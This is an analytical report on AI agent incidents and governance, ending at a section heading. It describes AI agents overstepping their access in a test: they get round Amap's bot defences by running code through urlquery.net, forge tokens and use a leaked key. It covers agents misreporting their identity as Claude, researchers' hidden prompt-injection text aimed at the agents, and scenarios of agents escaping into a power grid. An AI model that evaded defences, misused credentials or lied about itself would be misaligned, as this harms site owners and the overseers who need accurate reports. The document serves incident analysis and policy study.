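The volunteers call themselves the Swarmchasers. Some of them met at a hackathon in San Francisco, and members share their finds on Discord. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes their work in September, after Reuters published a story about the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. One member gave the published evidence to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and phrases. By 10 September the group said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, although most finds were only a handful of posts and nobody had independently confirmed much of the work.

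The Amap investigation relied on public records. Amap expects visitors to use a normal browser, which stores cookies and runs the site's code to produce an access token. It sometimes also sets a puzzle to screen out bots. The agents' tools sent plain automated requests, which Amap blocked. The agents then used urlquery.net, a free security service that opens suspicious web addresses in its own browser and publishes a record of each scan. They put small programs inside web addresses and submitted the addresses for scanning. The service's browser ran the programs, which tried to load Amap's data and send it to inboxes on webhook.site, where anyone can set up a public address for receiving data.

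The researchers published a preliminary report on 4 October and a full one on 14 October. The preliminary report covered 2,048 scans, 1,810 of them from 4 October alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data*. Reuters, in a report carried as The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, put the final total at 2,818, while other outlets reported more than 2,600. Either number overstates the size of the operation, because the agents tried many times for each place. The scans up to 4 October concerned only 216 places, and no more than about 15 runs were active at once. However, urlquery's records would not include requests the agents' machines sent directly to Amap.

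The researchers found no sign that the agents were communicating with one another, so they called the group a fleet, meaning many agents doing similar jobs in parallel, rather than a swarm.

The agents were persistent but not very successful. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* reports that, of 2,372 scans up to 4 October, nearly half ended on an empty Amap page or a login prompt, and almost a quarter on a blank tab. The agents tried to forge Alibaba's access tokens, apparently without success. They also sent 57 requests to four test servers that Alibaba had not opened to the public, but there is no evidence that any of the servers answered. They obtained some entrance figures; one agent learned, for example, that 71 per cent of visitors to Chengdu Zoo used the north gate. Most of these figures came through Jina, a service that reads web pages and can return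 copies up to 30 days old.

In the most troubling success, the agents used an access key that another company had left in its published source code. With this key and its security code, they obtained real data from Amap. The researchers could not tell whose account Amap billed for the requests, so a company with no part in the test may have paid for them.

### The evidence from Hong Kong

The best clue to the agents' location came from the inboxes, because webhook.site publishes the network address from which each was created. According to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’*, the researchers inspected 17 inboxes for the full report and traced all of them to Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong. They also had a few requests sent directly from the agents' machines, each of which had passed through a proxy (a server that forwards traffic) that identified itself as "hysandbox-ats". Tencent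 uses "Hy" as a short name for Hunyuan, its family of AI models.

One of these requests is particularly good evidence because it reached a new inbox one second after the inbox was created, and 35 seconds before the inbox's address appeared anywhere in public. At that point, only the environment that had created the inbox could have known the address, so a stranger could hardly have forged the link to Tencent's servers.

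But this evidence identified the machines much better than it identified their operator. As Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) points out, anyone can rent space on Tencent Cloud, and whoever runs a proxy chooses its name. Tencent did hold a security certificate for web addresses containing "hysandbox", but those addresses led to a different network in Beijing.

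The evidence about which models ran the agents was weaker still. Some 211 of the early scans were labeled "claude", the name of the American company Anthropic's models, and several agents later claimed to be Claude. The researchers doubted that they were. When they asked Hy3, one of Tencent's own models, what it was, it called itself Claude in 29 of 36 answers. Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026) reports that they also compared the agents' code with samples from several models and found it closer to Hunyuan and Z.ai's GLM, which Hugging Face had used in its investigation, than to Claude.

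The researchers favored the explanation that Tencent had given the agents the standard instructions from Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to call itself Claude Code. They thought it less likely that Tencent was testing models that another developer had trained on text written by Claude. The tests were small, and the researchers never established which models ran the agents.

### Who could have stopped the agents

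Alibaba's defences did the most to limit the agents. They ran on Alibaba's own services and needed no help from Tencent, although they could not stop other services from returning stored copies of Amap's pages. Alibaba could also cancel the exposed keys or complain to Tencent. It declined to comment, so outsiders do not know whether it did either, or whether it even noticed the fleet. It may not have, because an automatic filter can turn away thousands of requests without staff looking at them.

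The public web services could have acted as intermediaries to contain the fleet. For example, urlquery could have refused web addresses with programs packed into them. Its operators had some reason to consider this, because on 23 September the research group Transluce had described other agents using the service to get around restrictions. There is no report that urlquery, webhook.site or Jina took any action against the fleet. Stricter rules at urlquery would also have had a drawback for outsiders, because the Swarmchasers found the agents through its public scans. If urlquery had blocked them, the agents might have moved to a service that publishes nothing.

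Tencent could have stopped the agents at the source by ending the evaluation or cutting the proxy's internet access. It is unclear when anyone there first heard of the problem. The activity stopped for about eight hours on 5 October, the day after the preliminary report, and then resumed using the same inbox. In the meantime, an unidentified third party had left a note in that inbox that cited the report and advised the operator to move to new infrastructure, which would have hidden the fleet without stopping it.

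Tencent had not officially answered the Swarmchasers' questions by the time they published the full report, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*. However, people close to the company told the researchers that the agents were running on third-party models. Somebody who knew about the test had therefore heard of the findings before 14 October, though perhaps not before the fleet stopped.

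The last recorded activity was on 8 October. A person close to Tencent told The New York Times that the experiment had finished, its reporter writes in Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026). If so, the agents may have stopped because their work was done, without any outside body containing them. Staff may instead have returned from China's National Day holiday, which usually fills the first week of October, read about the fleet and switched it off. Tencent has not explained why the agents continued for four days after the preliminary report.

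The Chinese and Hong Kong authorities had legal power over the company and its servers, but there is no report that either intervened. On 16 October, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that called for stronger assessment of AI risks. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI代理被指首现“失控”行为 官方提守牢AI安全底线* covers this general appeal alongside the Tencent case but mentions no order or inquiry directed at the company. There is also no report of an official warning from another government. The case involved the entrances to a zoo, so officials would have had little reason to hurry, and their inaction does not indicate how they would respond to a serious incident.

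### The messages to the agents

After publishing the preliminary report, the researchers noticed that some agents had begun to use the word "fleet", the report's term for them, and concluded that those agents had read it. The researchers then added text to the report's web page that most human readers would not see but a machine would find. In it, they invited agents to write to an inbox if they needed help fetching data, and asked the agents which model they were, what task they had and who operated them.

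The invitation falsely suggested that the service had already helped other agents retrieve information and could connect them to an assistant able to control a computer. The researchers planned to answer the agents' questions with the help of an AI model. Rowan Howard-Jones, who set up the inbox, found about ten messages there the next day. The contact began on 7 October, a day before the fleet's last recorded activity.

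The agents were polite and sometimes guarded. One said it was checking map information but declined to describe its system, citing security. Another thanked the researchers after confirming that six place labels matched its own results. The researchers also invited Dylan Freedman, the New York Times reporter, to question the agents. About an hour after he asked them who they were, one replied in Chinese that it was a single assistant, Claude, answering a factual question for a user, and denied taking part in any coordinated action.

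The exchanges added some detail about the agents' tasks, but the urlquery and webhook.site records had already shown most of what the researchers learned. The agents' accounts of the services they had tried to use matched the researchers' observations, but their statements about themselves are poor evidence. They had probably read a report that named Tencent Cloud and discussed the "claude" label, so an agent that said it was in a Tencent sandbox may have been repeating the report. The claim to be Claude was probably false. An agent that sees only its own task also cannot know whether others are coordinating.

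The risks of the Swarmchasers' hidden text were mostly hypothetical here, but they would be serious with more capable agents. Attackers also hide instructions in web pages to redirect AI systems, a technique called prompt injection. The Swarmchasers offered to help the agents get the data that Amap was refusing them, which could have encouraged the agents to continue. An agent holding stolen passwords might have sent them to the inbox. Because the hidden text was on a public page, it could also mislead any other AI tool that read it, including one working for an ordinary reader. METR and Redwood Research examined the records of OpenAI's agents with the company's consent, but nobody had authorised the Swarmchasers to intervene in a running test. If the agents had reacted badly, nobody would have been clearly responsible.

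This experiment was defensible with agents that were looking up zoo entrances, though its results were modest. It would be a poor model for dealing with an agent inside a hospital network, where a false message could change the system's behaviour before anybody was ready to stop it. There, researchers would do better to warn the operator and the target privately, and to leave contact with the agent to people who can shut it down.

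### Tencent's reply and the effect of publicity

Tencent replied publicly on 16 October, two days after the full report. In a post on X, its Hunyuan unit said that the agents had been part of evaluations of third-party models and that the activity had not come from its own models. It acknowledged that "some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior", but said that its review had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. It also said it was tightening network access controls and the monitoring of agents. Reuters described this as apparently the first time a major Chinese company had acknowledged rogue behaviour by AI agents.

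The admission settled who was operating the agents, which the researchers could not prove from network records. Outsiders could check that the agents had browsed in ways an operator would not normally want, and that the inboxes came from Tencent's servers in Hong Kong. They could not verify that the models belonged to third parties, because Tencent did not name them. The resemblance to GLM fits Tencent's account and the resemblance to Hunyuan counts against it, but neither is strong evidence.

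Tencent's finding of no coordination agrees with the public scans, but those scans would not show messages sent inside Tencent's own network, and OpenAI's agents had communicated through an internal package store. "No deliberate targeting" may be true in the sense that nobody at Tencent meant to attack Alibaba. But the tasks required figures that Amap displays, and the agents had no ordinary browser to open it in. As TechRadar argues, getting around the defences was almost the only way to find a correct answer. Someone had probably designed a test that agents could hardly pass by permitted means, as with the unsolvable tasks in OpenAI's benchmark.

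Outsiders also cannot confirm the new controls. The agents had not returned by 14 October, but a completed evaluation would explain their absence equally well. Tencent did not announce an independent inquiry.

Publicity probably led to Tencent's public admission. The company had not officially answered the volunteers' questions, but it replied within two days once the full report was out and international media had picked up the story. It replied on X, which is blocked in mainland China, so it was presumably addressing readers abroad. A company with foreign customers and investors has reason to care what those readers think. Publicity may have had less effect on the rest of the industry. ByteDance, another large Chinese developer, announced a new AI safety team in the same week, but it sent its internal email about the team a day before the full report came out.

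The admission also carried little risk for Tencent. It only had to acknowledge some clumsy browsing during a test that had already ended, and it could attribute the behaviour to other companies' models. If its agents had stolen patient records, a similar admission would have exposed it to lawsuits and official punishment, so it would have had much more reason to stay silent.

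## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

Tencent's agents were seeking another Chinese company's data, so no foreign government had much reason to ask Beijing about them. If they had been forging access tokens for an American bank, Washington would have needed someone in Beijing to call. At their summit in Washington, which ended on 25 September 2026, three days before the agents' first recorded activity, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for such incidents. Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) describes it as the first publicly announced framework for the two leading AI powers to contact each other directly about incidents. No third party takes part, so nobody outside the two governments would receive or check a warning.

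### What the two governments agreed

During Trump's visit to China in May, the two leaders agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI (Gong, 2026, *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI*). An agreement in September added a channel for AI incidents. Each government described the September agreement in a few sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. In the American version, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents. The Chinese version, published a day later, is almost identical, but it uses "AI" instead of "SI" and schedules the exchange in November rather than by November.

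Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Both governments apparently mean the same technology, so the difference is mostly diplomatic. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so a government that wanted to avoid a question in a dispute could argue that the term didn't cover a misbehaving agent.

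The September texts left out nearly everything about how the channel would work. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House named no starting date and no agency to run the line.

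Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the American preparations, gave a few more details in a speech in New York on 10 November. He described a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). "Serious" implies a threshold, and "alerting" suggests that a government might report an incident before the other side asks. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. His prepared remarks gave only the American position, and China has not published matching commitments.

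Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The American broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding.

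Without a text, it is hard to know how much the presidents agreed. In the same interview, Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the second phrase would leave smaller strikes to machines. Being "involved" could also mean choosing each target or approving a long list of them. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving such detail. If one side later accused the other of breaking the understanding, they would have only Bessent's recollection of it to refer to.

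Neither government had announced an opening date for the channel by late November. The presidents are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What counts as an incident

A useful channel needs an agreed definition of an incident, and the two governments have not published one. Specialists who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen meeting differed on what would count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected a warning whenever an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would have counted under Triolo's test but probably not under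 Chan's.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tried out a more precise definition in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Their framework sorts incidents by whether they call for international coordination ("escalate"), shared information or support ("alert"), or no international response ("discard"). An assessor works through eight criteria in order.

The assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether existing rules exclude the area where the incident occurred. Three kinds of event then escalate immediately, before anybody has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. For other events, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause, so that many small harms can count together. The next criteria concern the type and severity of the harm, whether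 containment requires other countries' help, and whether permanent damage in one country affects others. The eighth criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere.

The team applied the framework to ten incidents.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Espionage by a China-linked group using Anthropic's Claude; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; propaganda websites built to contaminate AI training data |
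| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed AI role; AI targeting by the Israeli military; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The military case concerned Lavender and The Gospel, two systems that Israel's armed forces reportedly used to identify targets. The assessors stopped at the second criterion, so they never reached the questions about how many people the systems had harmed. The framework by Gomez and colleagues follows existing regulations, many of which exclude military uses, and adds no exclusions of its own.

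A channel with the same rule would miss some of the incidents most likely to start a war. If a Chinese naval drone misread an American ship's movements and attacked, the civilian AI line would not cover it. The Shenzhen understanding concerns military AI, but no public information connects it to the channel. The militaries may get a separate arrangement, because the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Without a rule on which incidents each line handles, the drone attack could lead to an argument about which one to use.

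The espionage case would also be awkward because the framework escalated it at once, and in a bilateral channel the American message to Beijing would have amounted to an accusation. Gomez and colleagues deliberately left intent out of their criteria because responders can rarely determine it in the first hours, and because international health rules require notice of an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent is sensible for the channel too, since a government could then report agents in its networks without first deciding who sent them.

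The test is modest evidence that such a definition would work. The team chose the incidents and applied its own framework to them. It acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. Neither the United States nor China has adopted the criteria.

### The domestic reports behind a warning

Governments can only share what they know through the channel, and developers usually learn of incidents first. Gomez and colleagues describe a detection asymmetry in which the developer can see that its model has escaped or that someone has stolen its weights, but has the least incentive to report it. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, add that the developer seldom sees the resulting harm in other people's systems. A foreign victim sees the damage but can only guess at the source. Triolo therefore argued that both governments need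 mandatory reporting at home before they can agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The domestic reporting rules are public, unlike the channel's own rules.

China has a more developed emergency system than the United States. Its Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any disaster into four phases, and the standards committee's 2025 guide for generative AI services applies them to AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe how the phases work in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

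In the first phase, prevention and preparedness, providers invest in safeguards and prepare response plans. For the second, monitoring and early warning, the guide recommends automatic, real-time checks on a model's inputs and outputs. The third, response and rescue, covers the emergency. In the last, recovery and reconstruction, providers assess their own response. The guide sorts incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

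Zhang and colleagues consider this a foundation with important gaps. Chinese rules require incident reporting but mainly address harmful content and ordinary security failures. To prepare for catastrophes, the researchers recommend that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safety measures at set thresholds. They also recommend dedicated lines of communication between developers and the authorities. The emergency guide is written for providers of AI services, so it is unclear whether it would cover an internal test such as Tencent's.

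Chinese regulators can nevertheless act quickly inside the country. After OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through technology companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team had warned that the agent might misinterpret instructions and delete emails or production data. A government with this much control over users could probably act on a foreign warning if it chose to.

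The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and incident reporting is left to the states. California requires large developers to report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours. A report to California's government does not automatically reach whoever answers the line to Beijing, and no public rule requires states to pass such reports on.

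California's definitions would also leave many early warnings unreported. As Gomez and colleagues read the law, theft of a model's weights becomes a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The only trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The intrusions at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal didn't kill or injure anyone, so American officials might have had no report to forward even if the channel had existed in June.

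### Who answers, how quickly, and with which secrets

Nobody outside the two governments knows who would staff each end of the channel. Bessent's leading role might suggest the US Treasury, but it would need technical help to read an intrusion log. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thought that a threat to nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two presidents. A workable channel probably needs both technical staff and access to the presidents. Engineers can compare network addresses within minutes, without waiting for a president to be woken and briefed, but they cannot promise, as a president can, that their government will hold back from retaliation.

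The person who receives a warning also has to know that it is genuine. Someone with access to an official's account could send a false alarm, and AI can now imitate voices so well that an ordinary telephone call is a poor basis for deciding whether to retaliate. The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, nicknamed the "red telephone", carried encrypted text between teleprinters. Written messages gave translators an exact text and left both sides with a record. An AI channel could use encrypted text too, and let officials confirm an urgent message by a second route, such as an embassy. The two governments have published nothing on this. Authentication would prove only who sent the message, and the sender might still be mistaken about the incident.

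Speed matters more than it did in most earlier crises. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to take over several groups of machines at Hugging Face. A message that waited overnight for someone in the other time zone would have arrived too late. The staff would need to acknowledge a warning within minutes and give a first real answer within hours, even if only to say that they were still investigating. No public document sets a deadline, and California's 24-hour rule for companies allows more time than that.

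Fear of revealing secrets may keep the governments from using the line. A power company's logs can reveal its network's layout and which defences failed, and the developer's logs can reveal the abilities of an unreleased model. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in periods of high tension, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could limit the first exchange to times, network addresses and digital fingerprints of suspicious files, which help to identify an intruder without revealing much else. Each side would also need to promise not to use the other's warnings to plan an attack, though neither could verify that the other was keeping its promise.

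### Agents in a power grid

Suppose an American company is testing AI agents, and some escape their test environment and enter the network of a power company in eastern China. Engineers there notice an intruder reading the settings of machines that control substations, but the power is still on.

The two countries might classify this event differently under Gomez and colleagues' criteria. The American company has lost control of its agents, which calls for immediate escalation, but it may not know this yet. The Chinese engineers can see a network break-in and perhaps signs of AI, with no serious harm so far. On that evidence, the case is a near miss and would lead only to an alert. If the agents belonged to the American military, a scope rule like the one in the stress test would exclude the case.

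Beijing decides to use the channel anyway. Its first message can warn of the intrusion and give its times, its source addresses and the fingerprints of files left behind. Washington can acknowledge the message and say that it ordered no attack. Beijing can then ask Washington to have the agents shut down, and American officials can take the addresses to the cloud host, identify the customer and pass the request on to that company. If the company cooperates, it could end the run quickly, but it would have to find every copy. OpenAI at first missed one in July.

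Meanwhile, the power company can disconnect its control systems from the affected network without waiting for anyone. During these hours, the channel would mainly help discourage Chinese commanders from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack and responding in kind.

The channel would not give Chinese investigators access to the American servers. They could ask for logs, but Washington could refuse or send an edited set. The channel also could not compel the company or the American government to act. If Washington ignored the request, Beijing would have only the tools it already had, such as public accusation, countermeasures or sabotage.

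The hardest thing for a government to prove is that it did not order the intrusion, because a government that had ordered it would issue the same denial. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Even a fast shutdown would be ambiguous, because Chinese officials might conclude that the Americans had controlled the agents all along.

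Washington could make its denial more credible by sending a list of the passwords the agents had stolen and the hidden access they had set up in the Chinese network, since an attacker would want to keep both. The power company could check each item in its own systems and close it off. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched stolen credentials in a similar way in July. The list would make a continuing attack harder, though it would not prove that the intrusion had been accidental or that the list was complete.

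The roles could be reversed, with Chinese agents in an American grid. Beijing's control over its companies might let it stop the one responsible faster, but would also make it harder for Americans to believe that the company had acted alone. Four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. An official who believes this may take an honest warning from Beijing as a confession or a trick.

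### Earlier crisis lines

The United States and China have managed at least one dangerous accident without a neutral party. On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. Each government blamed the other's pilot. A direct telephone line had linked the two presidents since 1998, yet American officials struggled in the first hours to reach anybody senior in Beijing. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after the American ambassador delivered a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without verbal clearance. Washington did not accept blame for the collision, but Beijing could present the letter to its public as an apology.

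Ordinary diplomats achieved this without needing an outside body to establish who was at fault. But the plane was already on the ground and could do no further damage while they argued over the wording, whereas agents in a power grid would keep working. China also had the plane and examined it for three months before returning it in pieces. In the grid case, the equivalent evidence would be on servers in the other country.

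The second precedent, a secure telephone link that the two defence ministries agreed on in 2008, is less encouraging. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined the call, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two countries' defence ministers did not hold another substantive conversation until April 2024.

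The equipment worked in 2023, but Beijing refused the call to show its anger. It had suspended several military dialogues for a similar reason in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Washington has tended to regard crisis lines as safety equipment that should work however bad relations are, while Beijing has treated its willingness to talk as something the other side must earn by its behaviour. If Beijing's approach has not changed, the AI channel would be most likely to go unanswered after a serious attack, when the two governments would need it most.

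An AI incident might still give Beijing a stronger reason to answer than the balloon did. By the time Austin called, the United States had shot the balloon down, and China had little to gain from talking. But if Chinese AI agents were loose in an American power grid and Beijing stayed silent, the United States could retaliate for something Beijing had not ordered. Chinese officials would have this reason to answer only if they knew or suspected that the agents were theirs. If they were unsure, they might prefer to investigate before saying anything, as OpenAI did after it discovered the Medicare breach.

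The best evidence that such a line can work between adversaries comes from the Moscow–Washington hotline. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid and had no other purpose. The message explained a movement that Soviet forces in the area could observe. The other side can observe much less of what software does, so a denial in an AI incident would need supporting evidence of the kind in the password list.

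Hotline staff also exchanged test messages every hour, so both ends knew that it worked and that someone was there. *Before the first AI crisis*, by the American security specialists Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Its full title calls for "a habit of talking", which regular exchanges about small incidents could create. For example, Washington could have told Beijing what it knew about the Hugging Face attack, and Beijing could have told Washington what it knew about Tencent's agents. Neither account would have revealed much that was not already public, and the officials would have learned whom to call.

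A neutral body could help when the two governments don't believe each other, but they disagree on whether they want one. China's foreign ministry favours a central role for the United Nations in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, while Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the limited September agreement may be close to the most the relationship can bear. If he is right, the practical choice for now is between a bilateral channel and none. A channel would be worth having for accidents that both governments want to end, provided they staff it before they need it. It would offer little protection if one government had launched the agents on purpose or wanted to hide what the agents had done.

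## Suppliers that restrict or cut off a military customer

A government that has deliberately launched an AI agent is unlikely to report it through an incident channel, but it may be renting the computers the agent runs on. A cloud host, satellite operator or AI developer can withdraw its service without the customer's consent and without entering the customer's territory. Domain registries and hosting companies have used similar powers against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

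Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025, and SpaceX cut off Russian troops in Ukraine in 2026. Also in 2026, the US Department of Defense expelled the AI developer Anthropic, partly because it feared that Anthropic might interfere with its systems. No AI system malfunctioned in these cases. The disputes were about what armed forces did with working products. The cases are good evidence of what a supplier can physically do, but weaker evidence of how it would handle a system that nobody controls.

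### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service for mass surveillance. According to AFSC, a Quaker campaign group that is strongly critical of Israel, the unit had stored millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank (*Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*). Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the unit's services.

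Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, presented this decision as one any company could make about what to offer its customers. "Microsoft is not a government or a country," he wrote. "We are a company." He said its policy was not to supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft's reviewers worked from the company's own business records and did not read the stored files because, Smith said, the company respected its customers' privacy. According to WN Hub's *Microsoft has "ceased and disabled" certain services to Israel's Ministry of Defence* (2025), the evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Such records, which a cloud company needs for billing, show how much a customer stores and where, but a large archive of phone calls looks much the same in them as any other large archive. Microsoft therefore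 needed the journalists, whose sources knew what the files contained. A few months earlier, without that information, it had said that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza.

Microsoft cut off only some of its services to the Israeli defence ministry (IMOD). Crouse (2025), in *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*, quotes Smith as saying that the company disabled "specified IMOD subscriptions and their services", including some cloud storage and AI services. Its cybersecurity services to Israel continued, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025).

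Microsoft's cutoff probably came too late to affect the archive. The Guardian later reported, in an article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud service. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian, so the destination is unconfirmed. Microsoft acted 50 days after the first article, so if the sources were right, the archive had left weeks earlier. Losing Azure's AI services may still have slowed the unit's work.

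The article that gave Microsoft its evidence also warned the customer. An operator with the same warning could move an AI system even faster, because a model's weights take up far less space than millions of recorded calls. However, the operator would also need suitable chips at the new location.

### Starlink in the war in Ukraine

Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service. Users connect through a small dish, called a terminal, which needs a continuous signal from SpaceX's satellites. SpaceX can withhold that signal from a particular place or terminal.

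Suppliers first restricted military customers by location. In 2022, Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink around Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered Starlink coverage shut off in parts of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

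SpaceX also blocked Starlink inside Russia, but terminals began to work as they approached the Ukrainian border, according to the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press (2026). Russian forces had acquired thousands of them, many through the black market in Central Asia, TechSpot reports. They used them to keep units in contact and guide drones. SpaceX could not extend the block to the whole front because Ukrainian troops were also using Starlink there, The Washington Times (2026) notes.

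Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked SpaceX to restrict Russian use of Starlink. *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* explains that Russian forces were attaching terminals costing about $400 to drones so that operators could steer the drones onto targets by live video. One such drone was widely believed to have been used in a deadly attack on a passenger train in the Kharkiv region in January 2026.

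SpaceX and Ukraine introduced two restrictions. The first was a speed limit that disconnected any terminal moving faster than about 75 to 90 km/h, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). This stopped fast attack drones without anyone having to identify the terminal's owner. On 1 February, Musk wrote that the steps against unauthorised Russian use seemed to have worked and offered to do more. The second restriction was a list of approved terminals. Users in Ukraine had to register them with DELTA, a military communication platform, or Diia, the government's app for public services, according to Kolomychenko (2026) in Carnegie Politika. Unregistered terminals stopped working.

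Russian military channels began reporting mass Starlink failures on the evening of 4 February. In *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’* (Post, 2026), a Ukrainian deputy battalion commander said that Russian pilots now had to pass on information by radio, which he could intercept. Russian commentators confirmed that the restriction hurt Russian forces. One channel quoted in The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* complained that Musk was helping Ukraine to kill Russian soldiers.

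The effect on the fighting is harder to establish. A source in Ukraine's General Staff claimed that Russian assaults had declined in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Euromaidan Press reported that Ukrainian forces retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, but official Ukrainian sources did not comment. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, agreed that Russian communications had deteriorated but also described Russian advances around Kostiantynivka and Kupiansk in the same period. The cut-off quickly disrupted Russian communications and probably helped the Ukrainian counterattacks without stopping the Russian offensive.

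The relief was also likely to be temporary. Kolomychenko judged that the Russian army could replace Starlink, and Post's report quotes the view that Russia had alternatives but needed time to expand them. Ukrainian soldiers and civilians had to register their terminals or lose their connections. The list also depends on honest registration, since a terminal registered by a Ukrainian and passed to a Russian unit would look legitimate.

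SpaceX was in a favourable position to act. Ukraine's recognised government had asked for the restriction on its own territory, and SpaceX had no contract with the Russian units to break. Ukraine also told SpaceX whose terminals were whose, which SpaceX could not learn from its satellites.

### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

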